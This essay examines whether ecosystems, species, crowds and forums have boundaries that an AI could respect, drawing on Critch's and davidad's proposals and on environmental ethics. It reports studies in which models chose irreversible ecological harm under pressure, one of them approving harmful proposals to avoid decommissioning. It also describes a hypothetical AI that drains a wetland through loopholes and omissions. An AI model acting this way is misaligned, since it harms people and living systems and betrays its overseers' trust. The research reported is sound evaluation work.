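# Ecosystems, species and loose collectives as entities without clear boundaries

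## What a boundary is, and which entities seem to lack one

A living thing has a boundary that keeps its inside apart from its outside, such as a bacterium's membrane or an animal's skin. If that separation fails badly enough, the organism dies. Some AI safety researchers have therefore proposed a rule that AI systems should leave these boundaries intact, whatever else they do. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (Chris Lakin, 2023) collects such proposals, including one by the researcher known as davidad that an AI should "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings".

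The rule that an AI must not breach the boundaries of living things is easy to picture for a cell or a person. It is much harder to picture for a forest, a river, a species or an online community, because none of these has an obvious membrane and several do not clearly maintain themselves. What an AI following this rule owes a reef or a crowd depends first on what a boundary is, and then on biology, ethics and law.

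### Critch's definition

The fullest definition in this literature comes from Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. Critch defines a living system by four conditions:

- (a) It is a part of the world.
- (b) One subsystem of it, the boundary, approximately separates another subsystem, the inside (Critch's word is "viscera"), from the rest of the world, so that causes on one side reach the other by way of the boundary.
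- (c) The boundary has active features, which carry influence outward, and passive features, which carry influence inward.
- (d) The boundary and the inside together make decisions that keep all four conditions true, this one included.

Critch supposes that the complete state of the world at any moment divides into four non-overlapping pieces: the environment, the passive boundary, the active boundary and the inside. For a bacterium in a pond, the pond is the environment, receptors on the cell's surface belong to the passive boundary, the flagella that propel it belong to the active boundary, and the DNA and enzymes are inside. Time runs in steps, and each state of the world depends only on the one before. The definition requires, in the ideal case, that from one step to the next the environment does not act directly on the inside or the active boundary, and the inside does not act directly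 on the environment or the passive boundary.

The four pieces need not be regions of space, so the definition can cover large and scattered things. Critch's examples of boundaries include a garden fence and a national border, and Critch also describes humanity as a living system whose continued existence an AI should respect.

Scott Garrabrant, who works on a related formalism, doubted in reply that a boundary divides cleanly into active and passive features, since there may be features that both the inside and the environment control, and others that neither controls. Critch answered by assigning each feature to whichever side controls it more. This rule classifies the features, but it does not seem to resolve Garrabrant's worry that the resulting categories are not natural.

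Condition (d) is the unusual one. Critch defines a "decision rule" as any function that takes the present state of the inside and the boundary, but not the environment, and returns probabilities for the next state of the inside and the active boundary. If such a rule predicts the system's behaviour well over some stretch of time, little influence can have bypassed the boundary, and the system cannot have destroyed the arrangement that the rule describes. Critch defines a corresponding rule for the environment. If that rule also predicts well, the surroundings are hospitable enough for the system to last, and Critch suggests this as a definition of having a niche. None of this requires the system to optimize anything, which is one way Critch's account differs from active inference, a theory in which organisms act to keep their own surprise low.

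The decision rule also distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. Critch imagines two paramecia, single-celled organisms, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. The DNA crosses both boundaries, but each cell opened because of its own decision rule, so neither has violated the other's boundary.

### Markov blankets

Critch calls this kind of boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket" for short. "Directed" refers to the inward and outward channels.

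Suppose a dog barks at the doorbell and is deaf to everything else. Barking is then evidence that someone is at the door, so the visitor and the bark are statistically dependent. But the visitor affects the dog only through the bell. Once a person in the house knows whether the bell rang, news about who is outside adds nothing to a prediction about the dog. Statisticians call the visitor and the bark *conditionally independent* given the bell, and write

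p(visitor, bark | bell) = p(visitor | bell) × p(bark | bell).

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that does for a whole system what the bell does here. Once its values are known, the inside and the outside are statistically independent. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988 as an aid to calculation. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, explains that in a network of variables joined by arrows, a variable's blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Anyone who knows the blanket's values can ignore the rest of the network when estimating that variable.

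Every variable in every such network has a blanket, whether the network represents a cell or a stock market. Bruineberg and colleagues therefore distinguish a blanket in a scientist's model from a physical edge in the world, and argue that inferring the edge from the model requires premises that the mathematics does not supply. Beck and Ramstead, who make far more ambitious use of blankets, concede something similar in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), where they write that a blanket indicates a possible division of a system into two interacting parts "and nothing else". Their algorithm tracks the movement of small elements and labels each one as inside, boundary or environment. It found sensible objects in a simulated cell, but also in a burning fuse and in Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of swinging steel balls. Nobody thinks that a fuse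 is alive or has a claim to protection. If boundaries matter morally, it must be because of something more than the blanket, and the only candidate in Critch's definition is condition (d).

Living systems are also hard to fit to this idea for two reasons. First, they move and replace their material. Readers of Lakin's later post raised the case of a grasshopper, whose jump changes which bits of the world make up its blanket, and a slime mould cell can replace its entire membrane in ten minutes or less. Beck and Ramstead deal with this by letting the labels change over time, so that different matter can serve as the boundary at different times. Second, organisms and their surroundings act on each other continually. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, argue that this two-way coupling makes exact blankets unusual in living systems.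 Critch's definition still holds because it requires only approximate separation, but even a bacterium then meets it only to a degree, and any line between a bacterium and a reef has to be a threshold on a scale.

### How to measure a breach

Critch supplies the scale with a quantity from information theory. *Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The *mutual information* of two variables is the amount by which knowledge of one reduces uncertainty about the other. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, give it as

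I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

Here X and Y are the two variables, H(X) and H(Y) measure the uncertainty about each one alone, and H(X, Y) measures the uncertainty about the pair.

Critch defines *infiltration* as the mutual information between the environment's present state and the state of the inside and active boundary one step later, given the full present state of the inside and the boundary. This condition excludes light that strikes the eye and then informs the brain, because it came through the boundary. Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, defines a boundary violation as infiltration in this sense across a human being's Markov blanket.

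In a toy example, a toxin outside a bacterium is present or absent with equal probability. One step later, an enzyme inside the bacterium is on or off, also with equal probability. If the cell's sensors do not respond to the toxin and nothing else in the cell's present state carries information about it, any connection between the toxin and the enzyme must bypass the boundary, for example through a puncture.

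If the enzyme's state matches the toxin's with probability 0.5, as it would by chance, the four possible combinations are equally likely. The pair then has an entropy of 2 bits, and infiltration is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If the states match with probability 0.75, halfway between chance and certainty, the two matching combinations have probability 0.375 each and the other two 0.125 each. The pair's entropy falls to about 1.81 bits, and infiltration is about 0.19 bits. If the states always match, the pair's entropy is 1 bit and infiltration is 1 bit, the most that a single fair bit can carry.

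The number has limits that will matter for larger systems. It measures dependence but not harm, so a poison and a harmless dye can score the same. Critch also leaves open whether to combine the values from many moments by taking their average or their maximum. If one step in a thousand has an infiltration of 1 bit and the others have none, the average is 0.001 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. Someone who cares about the single day on which loggers cleared a forest will prefer the maximum. Finally, the result depends on which histories of the world one treats as possible. If nothing disturbs a patch of still water in any of those histories, an outline drawn at random around it will look like an excellent boundary.

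### Six cases

The entries below show how well a bacterium and five less clear-cut entities meet the conditions. "Decisions" has its ordinary meaning, that the whole selects among possible responses to what reaches it. The entries are rough, and specialists dispute several of them.

| Entity | Separates inside from outside? | Maintains itself? | Makes decisions as a whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes, by a membrane with gates and channels | Yes, it repairs and rebuilds its membrane | In a thin sense: it responds to what it senses |
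| Coral reef | Partly: the rock has an outline, but seawater and larvae cross it everywhere | Partly: living polyps add to the rock they grow on | Not evidently |
| River | Partly: it has banks, but rain, groundwater and tributaries blur the rest | No: rain and gravity keep it running | No |
| Species | Not in space; descent and breeding mark its limits, often roughly | Disputed: its members reproduce, and it lasts as a result | No, with humanity a possible exception |
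| Crowd | Barely: people drift in and out | Hardly: it disperses when the occasion ends | Rarely |
| Online forum | Yes for accounts and posting rights, no for readers and ideas | Partly: moderators and members keep it up | Sometimes, through moderators or votes |

The reef is probably the hardest to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* describes a reef as calcite deposits together with polyps, the small animals that produce the deposits and grow on them. The polyps depend on single-celled algae living inside them for glucose, and the algae depend on the polyps for a place to feed. Conservation biologists often speak of the whole reef as a living thing that grows and dies. If a network of mutual dependence is what makes something an organism, the reef may be a better example than a polyp; otherwise, it is an ecosystem containing organisms. The choice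 between these descriptions depends on what one means by an organism as well as on the biological facts.

Krakauer and colleagues would not insist on the choice. They treat individuality as a matter of degree, allow individuals to contain other individuals, and find increased coordination even in loosely bound assemblages such as microbial mats. That seems the right way to read the table, where the most common answer is "partly". But "partly" covers three different shortcomings, which cause different problems for a rule about boundaries.

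Lacking a sharp edge is the mildest way to lack a boundary. An ant colony persists and adapts even though its workers wander apart, and Critch's definition doesn't require a continuous surface. But a vague edge makes measurement less precise. Two surveyors who draw the limits of a reef in different places will get different figures for infiltration. And since the sea acts on a healthy reef at every point, the figure may be high even before any dredging.

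A river has a clearer edge than a species does, at least along its banks, but it does not maintain itself. If engineers divert the water upstream, nothing in the dry bed acts to bring it back. The burning fuse is the extreme case, because it has a detectable boundary but all it does is use itself up. One can say what it would mean to leave the boundary of a river or a fuse intact, but the reason for doing so that applied to the cell is missing. A cell maintains its own boundary, and everything else it does depends on that boundary.

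An entity that makes no decisions cannot give permission for its boundary to be crossed. A patient can let a surgeon cut, and the paramecia can open to each other, but a reef cannot admit a marine biologist or turn away a ship. An AI that applied the rule to a reef could not tell a welcome crossing from an unwelcome one, so it would have to forbid all of them, allow all of them, or rely on someone else's judgment. Critch's formal notion of a decision rule is undemanding enough that a reef could qualify, and Critch does say that living systems are often not very agentic. But on that reading the condition would exclude only things that fail to perpetuate themselves, and it would no longer offer any account of consent.

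An entity can also have one of these shortcomings without the others. Some groups of people are *group agents*, organized so that they form judgments and act on them, and a well-run forum may be one even though its readership has no definite boundary. A species may be a single historical thing with organisms as its parts, as many philosophers of biology hold, without being able to make decisions.

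### Five views

Writers who have considered what humans or machines owe to such entities fall roughly into five camps. One holds that a whole deserves protection to the extent that it maintains the conditions of its own existence. Another holds that ecosystems and species matter in themselves, whether or not they have boundaries like a cell's. A third holds that only the members of a whole matter, so protecting a reef or a crowd means protecting the animals or people in it. Some lawyers and legislators hold that the law can draw a boundary where nature has not, by making a river or a forest a legal person and appointing a guardian to act for it. Some Earth scientists would set limits on measurable pressures, such as greenhouse gases or the loss of species, instead of relying on boundaries.

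## The view that protection should follow self-maintenance

The most developed proposals for protecting things that maintain themselves come from AI safety, in particular from Critch, Lakin and David Dalrymple (davidad).

Davidad wants to use boundaries to specify safety criteria for an AI's plans. Under davidad's proposal, the Open Agency Architecture, people keep a very capable AI in a box and take from it only plans for limited tasks, after verifying that each plan meets safety criteria written in mathematics. Davidad conjectures that there is a set of features, intelligible to humans, that a plan can feasibly keep at zero and that would make an existential catastrophe very unlikely if kept there. Most of these features would be breaches of boundaries.

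### The case for boundaries

Proposals about what an AI should do often begin with what people want, so they need a theory of preferences, including what to do when preferences conflict. The *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes Critch, who hopes to avoid this by treating boundaries as "more fundamental than preferences". Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, gives the example of respecting a bacterium by leaving its membrane alone, without working out what it prefers. This is an advantage for anyone worried about reefs and forests, which have no evident preferences. Critch also expects the principles for respecting boundaries to be simple enough to apply to other species and other scales of organization.

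Observers with different concepts should also be able to find the same boundaries in the same data, because a boundary in Critch's sense is a pattern in how parts of the world influence one another. Davidad wants a safety property that people can check even if the AI's way of describing the world is alien to theirs and keeps changing. A rule about which variables influence which might not need translating into the AI's concepts, as a rule about kindness would. It is unclear how far this works. One participant in the discussion of Lakin's post came to doubt that a breach is always an objective event, since it is not visible from every perspective.

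Finally, the rule would prevent many harms while relying on very few ethical assumptions. According to davidad, it would rule out deaths from violence and pandemics, though not from cancer, which happens inside a person's boundary. Lakin adds that it would rule out the manipulation of minds and the invasion of nations. Lakin is explicit that this is bare minimum safety. Someone whose boundary stays intact remains alive and in charge of what is inside it, but has no guarantee that anything good happens outside.

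### Whose boundaries count

In February 2024 Lakin put a series of claims to davidad and published the answers as *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*. The first claim was that "boundaries" means the boundaries of moral patients (beings with moral standing), "namely humans". Lakin added that the term also covers plants and animals to some degree, and maybe nations, institutions and other things. Davidad answered "yes, to first order", and said the ultimate goal was to formalize injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, at the most ambitious, excluding humans from cooperation.

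The AI proposals put humans first because humans are moral patients, and then use the boundary to specify what keeping them safe means. Self-maintenance alone would not produce this ordering. A bacterium meets Critch's conditions about as well as anything does, yet Lakin and davidad use it only as an illustration. The proposals therefore adopt the mechanism of the self-maintenance view but not its principle. Someone who held the principle strictly would owe something to every bacterium, and would owe a forest protection only to the extent that the forest maintains itself.

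Lakin also claimed that protecting boundaries would not be enough, because some things "aren't obviously contained by the boundaries we mean" and the AI's designers would have to specify them separately. Lakin's examples were clean water, clean air and "a tractably small set of other desiderata". Davidad agreed.

Davidad had explained the need for such a list a few days earlier, in reply to a reader of Lakin's post. The explanation depends on defining a breach by comparing two models of the world. In the simpler model, the outside affects the inside only through the boundary. The richer model has the same parts but also allows influences that bypass the boundary. An action breaches the boundary if it makes the simpler model predict worse relative to the richer one.

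The reader had asked about some awkward cases. Davidad answered that enclosing a house in concrete with its owner inside would probably be a breach, since people can normally walk to the nearby streets. Withholding a cure from a dying person would definitely not be a breach, because davidad does not count failing to take a beneficial action as an impact. Destroying all of someone's food sources without touching their body would "almost surely not" be a breach either. Davidad wrote that the agenda therefore also needs "a handful of constructive goals", such as clean water, sustenance and a hospitable atmosphere.

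Ecosystems would have to go on this second list because, like the air, a wetland is outside every person's skin but people depend on it. The list protects things differently from a boundary rule, which forbids something, because each item is a goal with a level that somebody has to set. Items are listed because humans need them, so a wetland would enter as a supplier of clean water and would lose its place if something else supplied the water more cheaply.

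### How a wetland could disappear without a breach

Suppose a company asks an AI to find water for a new farming district, and the AI proposes diverting a stream that feeds a wetland. Over several years the water table falls, the reeds die back, ponds dry out before their tadpoles mature, and the herons leave.

Nobody has touched the residents' bodies or tampered with their minds, and no army has crossed a border. The animals have a claim "to some degree", but if destroying a person's food sources is not a breach, destroying a heron's can hardly be one. An excavator that crushed the frogs would breach their boundaries, so the AI has a reason to choose the slower method. If the wetland depends on a sluice that the AI operates, the AI can stop operating it, since omissions do not count as breaches. Nothing on the second list has got worse either. A treatment plant keeps the drinking water clean,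 the air is no worse, and the district produces more food than before.

Giving the wetland a boundary of its own does not obviously help. Infiltration, Critch's measure of a breach, counts only influence that bypasses the boundary. A wetland normally takes in water through its streams, so a reduced flow through them does not bypass its boundary. Davidad allows that an input far outside a boundary's normal operating conditions can breach it, and a stream that stops altogether might qualify. But starvation is also far outside a human body's normal operating conditions, and davidad did not think that destroying a person's food sources breached the person's boundary. The underlying difficulty is that living things can die from lack of something they need, and a rule against intrusion is badly suited to cover such cases.

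A reader of the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* raised a human version of this problem. An AI might automate the whole economy, wait until people could no longer run it themselves, and then stop maintaining it. Everyone would die, even though the AI had violated no one's boundaries. Lakin replied that if the AI had promised its support, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft, and so a boundary violation. That reply may work for people, but it doesn't cover a wetland, because nobody makes promises to one.

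### Ways to close the gap

Davidad's position allows the most direct fix, which is to add wetlands, reefs and forests to the list. But each addition requires decisions, such as how much water a wetland should have, which species should live in it, and which past year to compare it with. The list would soon stop being "tractably small". It would also come to include a theory of what nature is worth, and boundaries were attractive largely because they seemed to make such theories unnecessary.

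Another reply is to count the harm that eventually reaches people. Wetlands hold back floods, and floodwater in a bedroom is a much better candidate for a breach than a dry pond. This would protect the many wetlands people depend on, but it works poorly when harm builds up from many small contributions. A participant in the discussion of Lakin's post imagined a billion AI systems that each add a trace of toxic gas to the air, harmless on its own but enough together to make the planet uninhabitable. If each action were tested separately, all of them could pass.

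One could respond by widening people's boundaries to include whatever they depend on. Some of the discussion is about extending a boundary to property, but a reader pointed out that most people's food sources belong to a farmer. Including property wouldn't protect the wetland either if the company owns the land, because the boundary would then protect the company's freedom to drain it. Another reader thought that every definition would fail, because a narrow boundary leaves easy ways to destroy its owner from outside, and a wide one overlaps with so many others that people breach it constantly. The wetland illustrates this dilemma, since a boundary wide enough to include a town's water supply also includes the fields of everyone upstream.

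A more radical suggestion from the same discussion was that friendships, companies and cities also have boundaries, each as strong as its members' efforts to preserve it. An AI would then weigh all the boundaries it could find, giving individual humans most of the weight. This suits loose collectives better than a yes-or-no list does, and one could extend it to a reef. But statistics cannot supply the weights, so they would have to come from another source.

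A commenter on the Lakin–davidad exchange pointed out that some boundaries have several reasonable locations, and that people must choose among them. The commenter's examples are property and the sovereignty of communities, which culture, local law and custom already settle differently from place to place. Designers could build AI systems to match the boundaries that the law protects now. This seems the most practical of the available repairs, because legislatures and courts have already drawn lines around some rivers and forests. But it gives up the hope that any competent observer could find the boundary in the data, and it does not help a wetland that no law mentions.

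### What developers ask of their models

Widely used AI systems act on written guidance from their developers and on dispositions acquired in training, rather than on formal boundaries.

OpenAI revised its guidance, the Model Spec, in October 2026 and organized it around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Losing the wetland is a foreseeable consequence of the diversion, so minimizing harm plausibly covers it. Whether a wetland, or a heron, is among "those affected" is open to interpretation.

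Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports a less prominent change that may matter more here. The principle on controlling and communicating side effects moved from the root level to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. The loss of a wetland is clearly a side effect, so under this principle alone, a company that wants the water can tell the model to disregard the loss. Mowshowitz regrets the change but passes on an assessment from Opus, an Anthropic model, that users could already override the principle. The revised text also puts more emphasis on violations of applicable law in explaining the purpose of root-level rules, so a wetland protected by statute may be safer than one that is not.

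Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which relies more on character and virtue. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies to Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic notes that some of its specialized models do not fully fit it. Relying on character leaves more to the model's own judgment, so it is important to know how models judge when an operator pressures them.

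### Testing models under pressure

Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, tried to measure this. With AI help, they wrote 40 scenarios, each an operational decision with at least one option that benefits all parties and at least one that does irreversible harm for near-term gain. They posed all 40 at six levels of pressure and scored the 22 in which the damage to a living system or to people could not be undone. They started with the open model Qwen3-30B and trained three more versions of it, at increasing intensity, on documents about how humans, the biosphere and AI depend on one another, many of them adapted from World Bank project evaluations. The entries below are the number of scenarios, out of 22, in which each version chose irreversible harm.

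| Pressure on the model | Untrained | Light training | Medium training | Heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Performance targets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One metric as the only goal | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat of decommissioning | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Instruction to ignore side effects | 14 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Maximum | 17 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Overall score | 0.250 | 0.004 | 0.027 | 0.086 |

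The overall score averages the six rates, with the first and last counting half, and runs from 0 (the model never chose the harm) to 1 (it always did). The untrained model never chose irreversible harm until the pressure rose, but did so in 64% and 77% of cases at the two highest levels. All three trained versions did far better, and not by refusing everything, since every version went ahead in 16 further scenarios where that was right, such as controlling crop pests. Surprisingly, the lightest training worked best, but that ordering is less certain than the main result. Updating the software library alone moved the untrained model's score from 0.250 to 0.196, a shift not much smaller than the gap between the lightest and heaviest training.

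Northen and Wang also scored 21 deployed models by a different procedure, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.000, the next five models scored between 0.114 and 0.232, and the rest ranged up to 0.927. Northen and Wang conclude that most deployed frontier models profess concern for living systems and then give way. The scores support the claim that the models give way better than the claim that they profess concern. Ten of the 21 models gave no usable rating of their own concern, and six of the other eleven showed a gap between their rating and their choices.

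A companion paper, *Teach reality, not ethics* (Northen and Wang, 2026), reports similar training on five open models. In one test, which is close to the wetland case, a model acts as a risk analyst who must approve or decline 47 development proposals that never name the ecological harm. Under threat of decommissioning, the untrained Qwen3.6-27B approved most of the harmful proposals and wrote in its memo that it was doing so to avoid being decommissioned. The trained version declined most of them. But the effect of training varied between tests. When Llama-3.3-70B had to divide a quota between a harmful source and a harmless one, training cut its harmful decisions from 70 in 300 to none. When it had to pick from fixed options, the trained model still chose badly in 14 of 22 scenarios at each of the two highest levels of pressure.

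A perfect score of 0.000 is also hard to interpret. Northen and Wang point out that it could reflect a deep disposition or a superficial one that their scenarios failed to expose. Claude models helped to write the scenarios and also scored best, which Northen and Wang acknowledge as a risk of circularity. They ran each test once. They also keep the scenarios private to stop them from leaking into training data, so outsiders cannot easily judge how realistic the choices are. Each scenario is a single hypothetical decision, so the test would miss gradual losses, such as a wetland that disappears through a thousand small permits.

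Northen and Wang also have a stake in the result. Both papers come from Bioaligned Labs, a non-profit that promotes this kind of training, and Northen disclosed being one of its founders in *Bioalignment* (2026), an earlier paper by the two. This is no reason to dismiss the numbers, especially as the trained models are public, but independent replication would be very useful.

The training's reasons for protection have little to do with self-maintenance. Northen and Wang teach models that people depend on living systems for things like pollination and fisheries, and that an AI depends on them for solutions in materials, energy and algorithms. If a wetland has no documented use to anyone, the remaining argument for protecting it is option value, because destroying something of unknown worth permanently gives up a choice.

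## The view that ecological wholes matter in themselves

*Ethical holism* is the view that ecosystems and species have moral standing of their own, in addition to any that their members have. Aldo Leopold, an American forester and wildlife ecologist, argued in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949) that people owe something to the land itself. He thought that protecting only what is useful to people would leave out most species. Wisconsin had about 22,000 native species of higher plants and animals, and he doubted that people could sell, eat or otherwise profit from more than 5 per cent of them. Conservationists who relied on economic arguments had to keep inventing uses for the rest.

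### The land ethic and its defenders

Leopold argued that people accept ethical limits on what they may do because they belong to communities whose members depend on one another. Ecology shows that humans also depend on soils, waters, plants and animals, which Leopold called "the land", so he concluded that the community includes the land and that the limits extend to it. He held that an action is right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", and wrong when it tends otherwise.

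The test does not mention individual organisms, human or otherwise. Leopold was a keen hunter, and thinning a deer herd that is stripping a mountainside of vegetation easily passes the test.

Leopold said little about why membership of a community should create duties. J. Baird Callicott, the philosopher who has done most to defend the land ethic, drew an answer from David Hume and Charles Darwin. Sympathy and loyalty evolved because they held groups together, and some of these feelings attach to the group itself, as patriotism does. Once people learn that they belong to a biotic community, they can come to feel the same way about it. A forest then has intrinsic value in the sense that people value it for itself, not only for its timber. The weakness of this account is that someone who feels nothing for swamps does not seem to be making a mistake. Callicott can answer that people share most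 of their moral feelings and that ecological knowledge redirects them, but the duty still depends on how human psychology happens to work.

Holmes Rolston, another founder of environmental ethics, sought an account of value that didn't depend on anyone feeling anything. An organism defends its own life whether or not anyone is watching, and Rolston counted that as value already present in nature. A species carries a form of life through thousands of generations, so extinction means the loss of the last individuals and of the process that produces new ones. Rolston granted that an ecosystem has no self to defend, but he thought it matters because it generates and sustains organisms and species. That inference needs a further premise, since a printing press can produce valuable books without being valuable in itself.

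All three assume that an ecosystem can be in better or worse condition. Ecologists have built indices of integrity, but interpreting them requires some idea of what good condition is.

### Closure in a bromeliad pool

The most careful recent attempt to supply that idea is the organizational account of function, which Nei Nunes-Neto, Alvaro Moreno and Charbel El-Hani applied to ecosystems in 2014. If a heart has the function of pumping blood, then a heart that does not pump is failing at something. Many philosophers explain this by natural selection, on the grounds that animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. Ecosystems do not obviously have such a history of selection, so the organizational account relies on what happens now. A part has a function if it helps to maintain a system that in turn maintains the part.

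The parts in question are *constraints*, things that channel a process without being changed by it over the time the process takes. Sfara and El-Hani (2023), in *Ecosystem health and malfunctions*, give the example of blood vessels, which make oxygen travel differently from the way it would in open air and which its passage leaves intact. Nunes-Neto, Saborido and colleagues (2016), in *Function and normativity in social-ecological systems*, take over a formal definition from Moreno and Mossio. A set of constraints has closure if every member meets two conditions:

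1. It depends directly on at least one other member.
2. At least one other member depends on it.

Nunes-Neto, Moreno and El-Hani's own example was a bromeliad, a tropical plant whose leaves form a rosette that can hold a pool of rainwater and fallen debris. The pool described below is a simplified version.

| Part | What it does | What it depends on | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bromeliad | Holds water and debris | Nutrients released by microbes | Larvae, microbes and spiders |
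| Insect larvae | Shred dead leaves | The pool | Microbes, which work faster on fragments |
| Bacteria and fungi | Turn fragments and droppings into dissolved nutrients | The pool and the larvae | The bromeliad |
| Spiders | Catch insects and drop waste into the rosette | The bromeliad, for shelter | Microbes, which feed on the waste |
| Rain | Fills the pool | Nothing in the pool | Everything in the pool |

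The first four entries meet both conditions. Rain fails the first condition because nothing in the pool causes it, so it counts as an outside influence no matter how much the pool depends on it. A bird that drinks there once fails the second condition.

If the larvae die, dead leaves pile up whole, the microbes release nutrients more slowly, and the plant grows fewer leaves to hold the water that the next larvae would need. One can then say that something has gone wrong in the pool without mentioning any human purpose, which Leopold's "integrity" did not allow. The account does not require a membrane either, because dependence determines what belongs to the pool.

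### Where the constraints stop

Taken literally, the two conditions do not pick out a single system. If all the parts of two bromeliads in different countries are put into one set, every part still depends on another member and supports one, so the set has closure even though the two pools are unconnected. The obvious repair is to require that following the lines of dependence leads from any member to any other. The pools then count as separate systems, and given a complete list of dependences, no part can belong to two systems.

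The repair makes the boundary exact but easily changed. If mosquitoes from each pool lay eggs in the other, dependence runs in both directions and the two pools become one system. In a real forest, insects link thousands of plants in this way.

The apple orchards that Nunes-Neto and colleagues describe in Bahia, Brazil, show how far an ecosystem's boundary can be extended. Apple trees feed wild bees, the bees pollinate the trees, the fruit feeds soil organisms, and these return nutrients to the trees. The soil organisms could presumably also live on fallen leaves, so their dependence on the bees is a matter of degree. Nunes-Neto and colleagues then add the farmers who tend the trees and the public banks that decide which kind of farming to fund. Including them is reasonable for understanding the orchard, but few holists set out to defend the good of a system that contains farmers and banks.

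The account also excludes things that many ecologists would include. On this view, bacteria that fix nitrogen have a function, but lightning that fixes nitrogen has none, because no organism controls it. Fire is part of the system in some cases and not in others. Sfara and El-Hani report that in some Eurasian forests, larches and pines keep fires near the ground, where the flames probably kill young spruces before they can reproduce. Those fires belong to the system because the larches and pines shape them and benefit from them.

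Clark (2025), in *Why the Liberality Criterion Is Dysfunctional for Theories of Ecological Function*, describes a case that raises both problems. Three species on an island sustain one another. A fourth species lives on a neighbouring island, and its colony on the first island survives only because new members keep crossing over. The neighbouring population therefore supports the first island but gets nothing in return. If closure covers only the first island, the neighbouring population has no function there, which seems too strict. If the system includes both islands, animals that never leave the neighbouring island have a function on the first island even though they never go there.

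Clark concludes that philosophers should stop demanding a perfect sorting and judge a theory by how well it helps ecologists understand what they study, with the research question setting the boundaries of a community. This is sensible advice for ecology. A holist in ethics can also accept blurred boundaries, since mountains have them too. Boundaries that move with the research question are harder to accept, because two ecologists could then disagree about which thing somebody had wronged without either being mistaken.

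Odenbaugh (2018), in *Ecological Functions in Ecosystem Ecology*, objects that ecologists rarely show that an ecosystem has closure. Lean (2020), in *Invasive species and natural function in ecology*, argues that large ecosystems don't have functions in any sense that could support conclusions about what ought to happen, though small clusters of populations may be organized in the right way to have them.

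Defenders of the account reply that closure comes in degrees, and that we can look for it in *modules*, groups of species with more links to each other than to the rest of a network. In 2007, Olesen and colleagues analysed 51 networks of plants and pollinators that together included almost 10,000 species. Every network of more than 150 species had modules, and modules averaged 32 species. This counts against the idea that only tiny systems have any structure. But about 40 per cent of the links in the modular networks ran between modules, and a link records only that an insect visits a flower, which is a much weaker relation than mutual dependence. So far, closure supports protecting the pool inside a bromeliad more strongly than it supports protecting the rainforest around it.

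### Persisting and doing well

Even if a large ecosystem has closure, a defender of this view must still show that the system can fare well or badly, and that people should care. Sfara and El-Hani defend the first claim by treating an ecosystem as unhealthy when it can no longer maintain itself. One attraction of this standard is that a species does not count as harmful merely for being foreign. In New Zealand, the introduced bumblebee *Bombus terrestris* pollinates at least 53 native plants and seems to do no harm, but elsewhere it competes with local bees for nest sites and spreads parasites.

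Sfara and El-Hani's most striking case of ill health fits the standard of self-maintenance less well. They report that goats and rats reached the Caribbean island of Redonda in the late 1500s, destroyed nearly all its trees and almost wiped out at least four species of lizard. A restoration programme began in 2017, so the damaged island had lasted for about four centuries. It may have been declining all that time, but if it was not, the goats, the rats and the remaining vegetation were maintaining themselves well. Redonda looks damaged because it lost so much of its plant and animal life, and judging it by that loss applies a different standard from self-maintenance.

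The account has a related difficulty with change. Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, examines it as a theory of organisms and finds that its simplest version gives a scientific basis only to the narrow purpose of keeping a stable organization going. A richer version, which allows for purposeful change, is hard to keep scientific. Applied to ecosystems, the simplest version implies that a pond that silts up over the centuries and becomes a meadow has failed completely as a pond, though most people would not call this damage.

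Sfara and El-Hani also attribute the ability to cope with changing conditions to the organisms. They consider an ecosystem healthy when its organisms are healthy enough to maintain it. They make ecosystem health easier to recognize by understanding it this way, but they also concede a good deal to those who think that only the members matter.

The second step, from function to duty, needs a moral premise that biology cannot supply. A candle flame may have rudimentary closure, but blowing it out isn't wrong. A society that sustained itself through slavery might also have closure, but people would have every reason to disrupt it.

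### Callicott without the superorganism

Callicott's ethic may not require ecosystems to be like organisms. In 2012 he rejected the old idea, held by the ecologist Frederic Clements and others, that an ecological community is a superorganism. He argued that ecosystems are too porous, changeable, poorly bounded and artificial to resemble organisms closely. His position is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ecology* describes as the prevailing opinion, that communities are more than aggregates but less than organisms. The philosopher Roberta Millstein, however, defends the view that they are individuals.

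Callicott then argued that organisms resemble ecosystems more than ecosystems resemble organisms. A person's cells contain mitochondria that live in partnership with them, many bacteria live in the gut and on the skin, and air, water and nutrients continually pass through the body. If a person is made up of relationships, Callicott reasoned, then duties also come from relationships with other people, various kinds of animals, human and biotic communities, and the biosphere. On this view, someone can have duties to a marsh even if it has no sharp edge and no purpose of its own.

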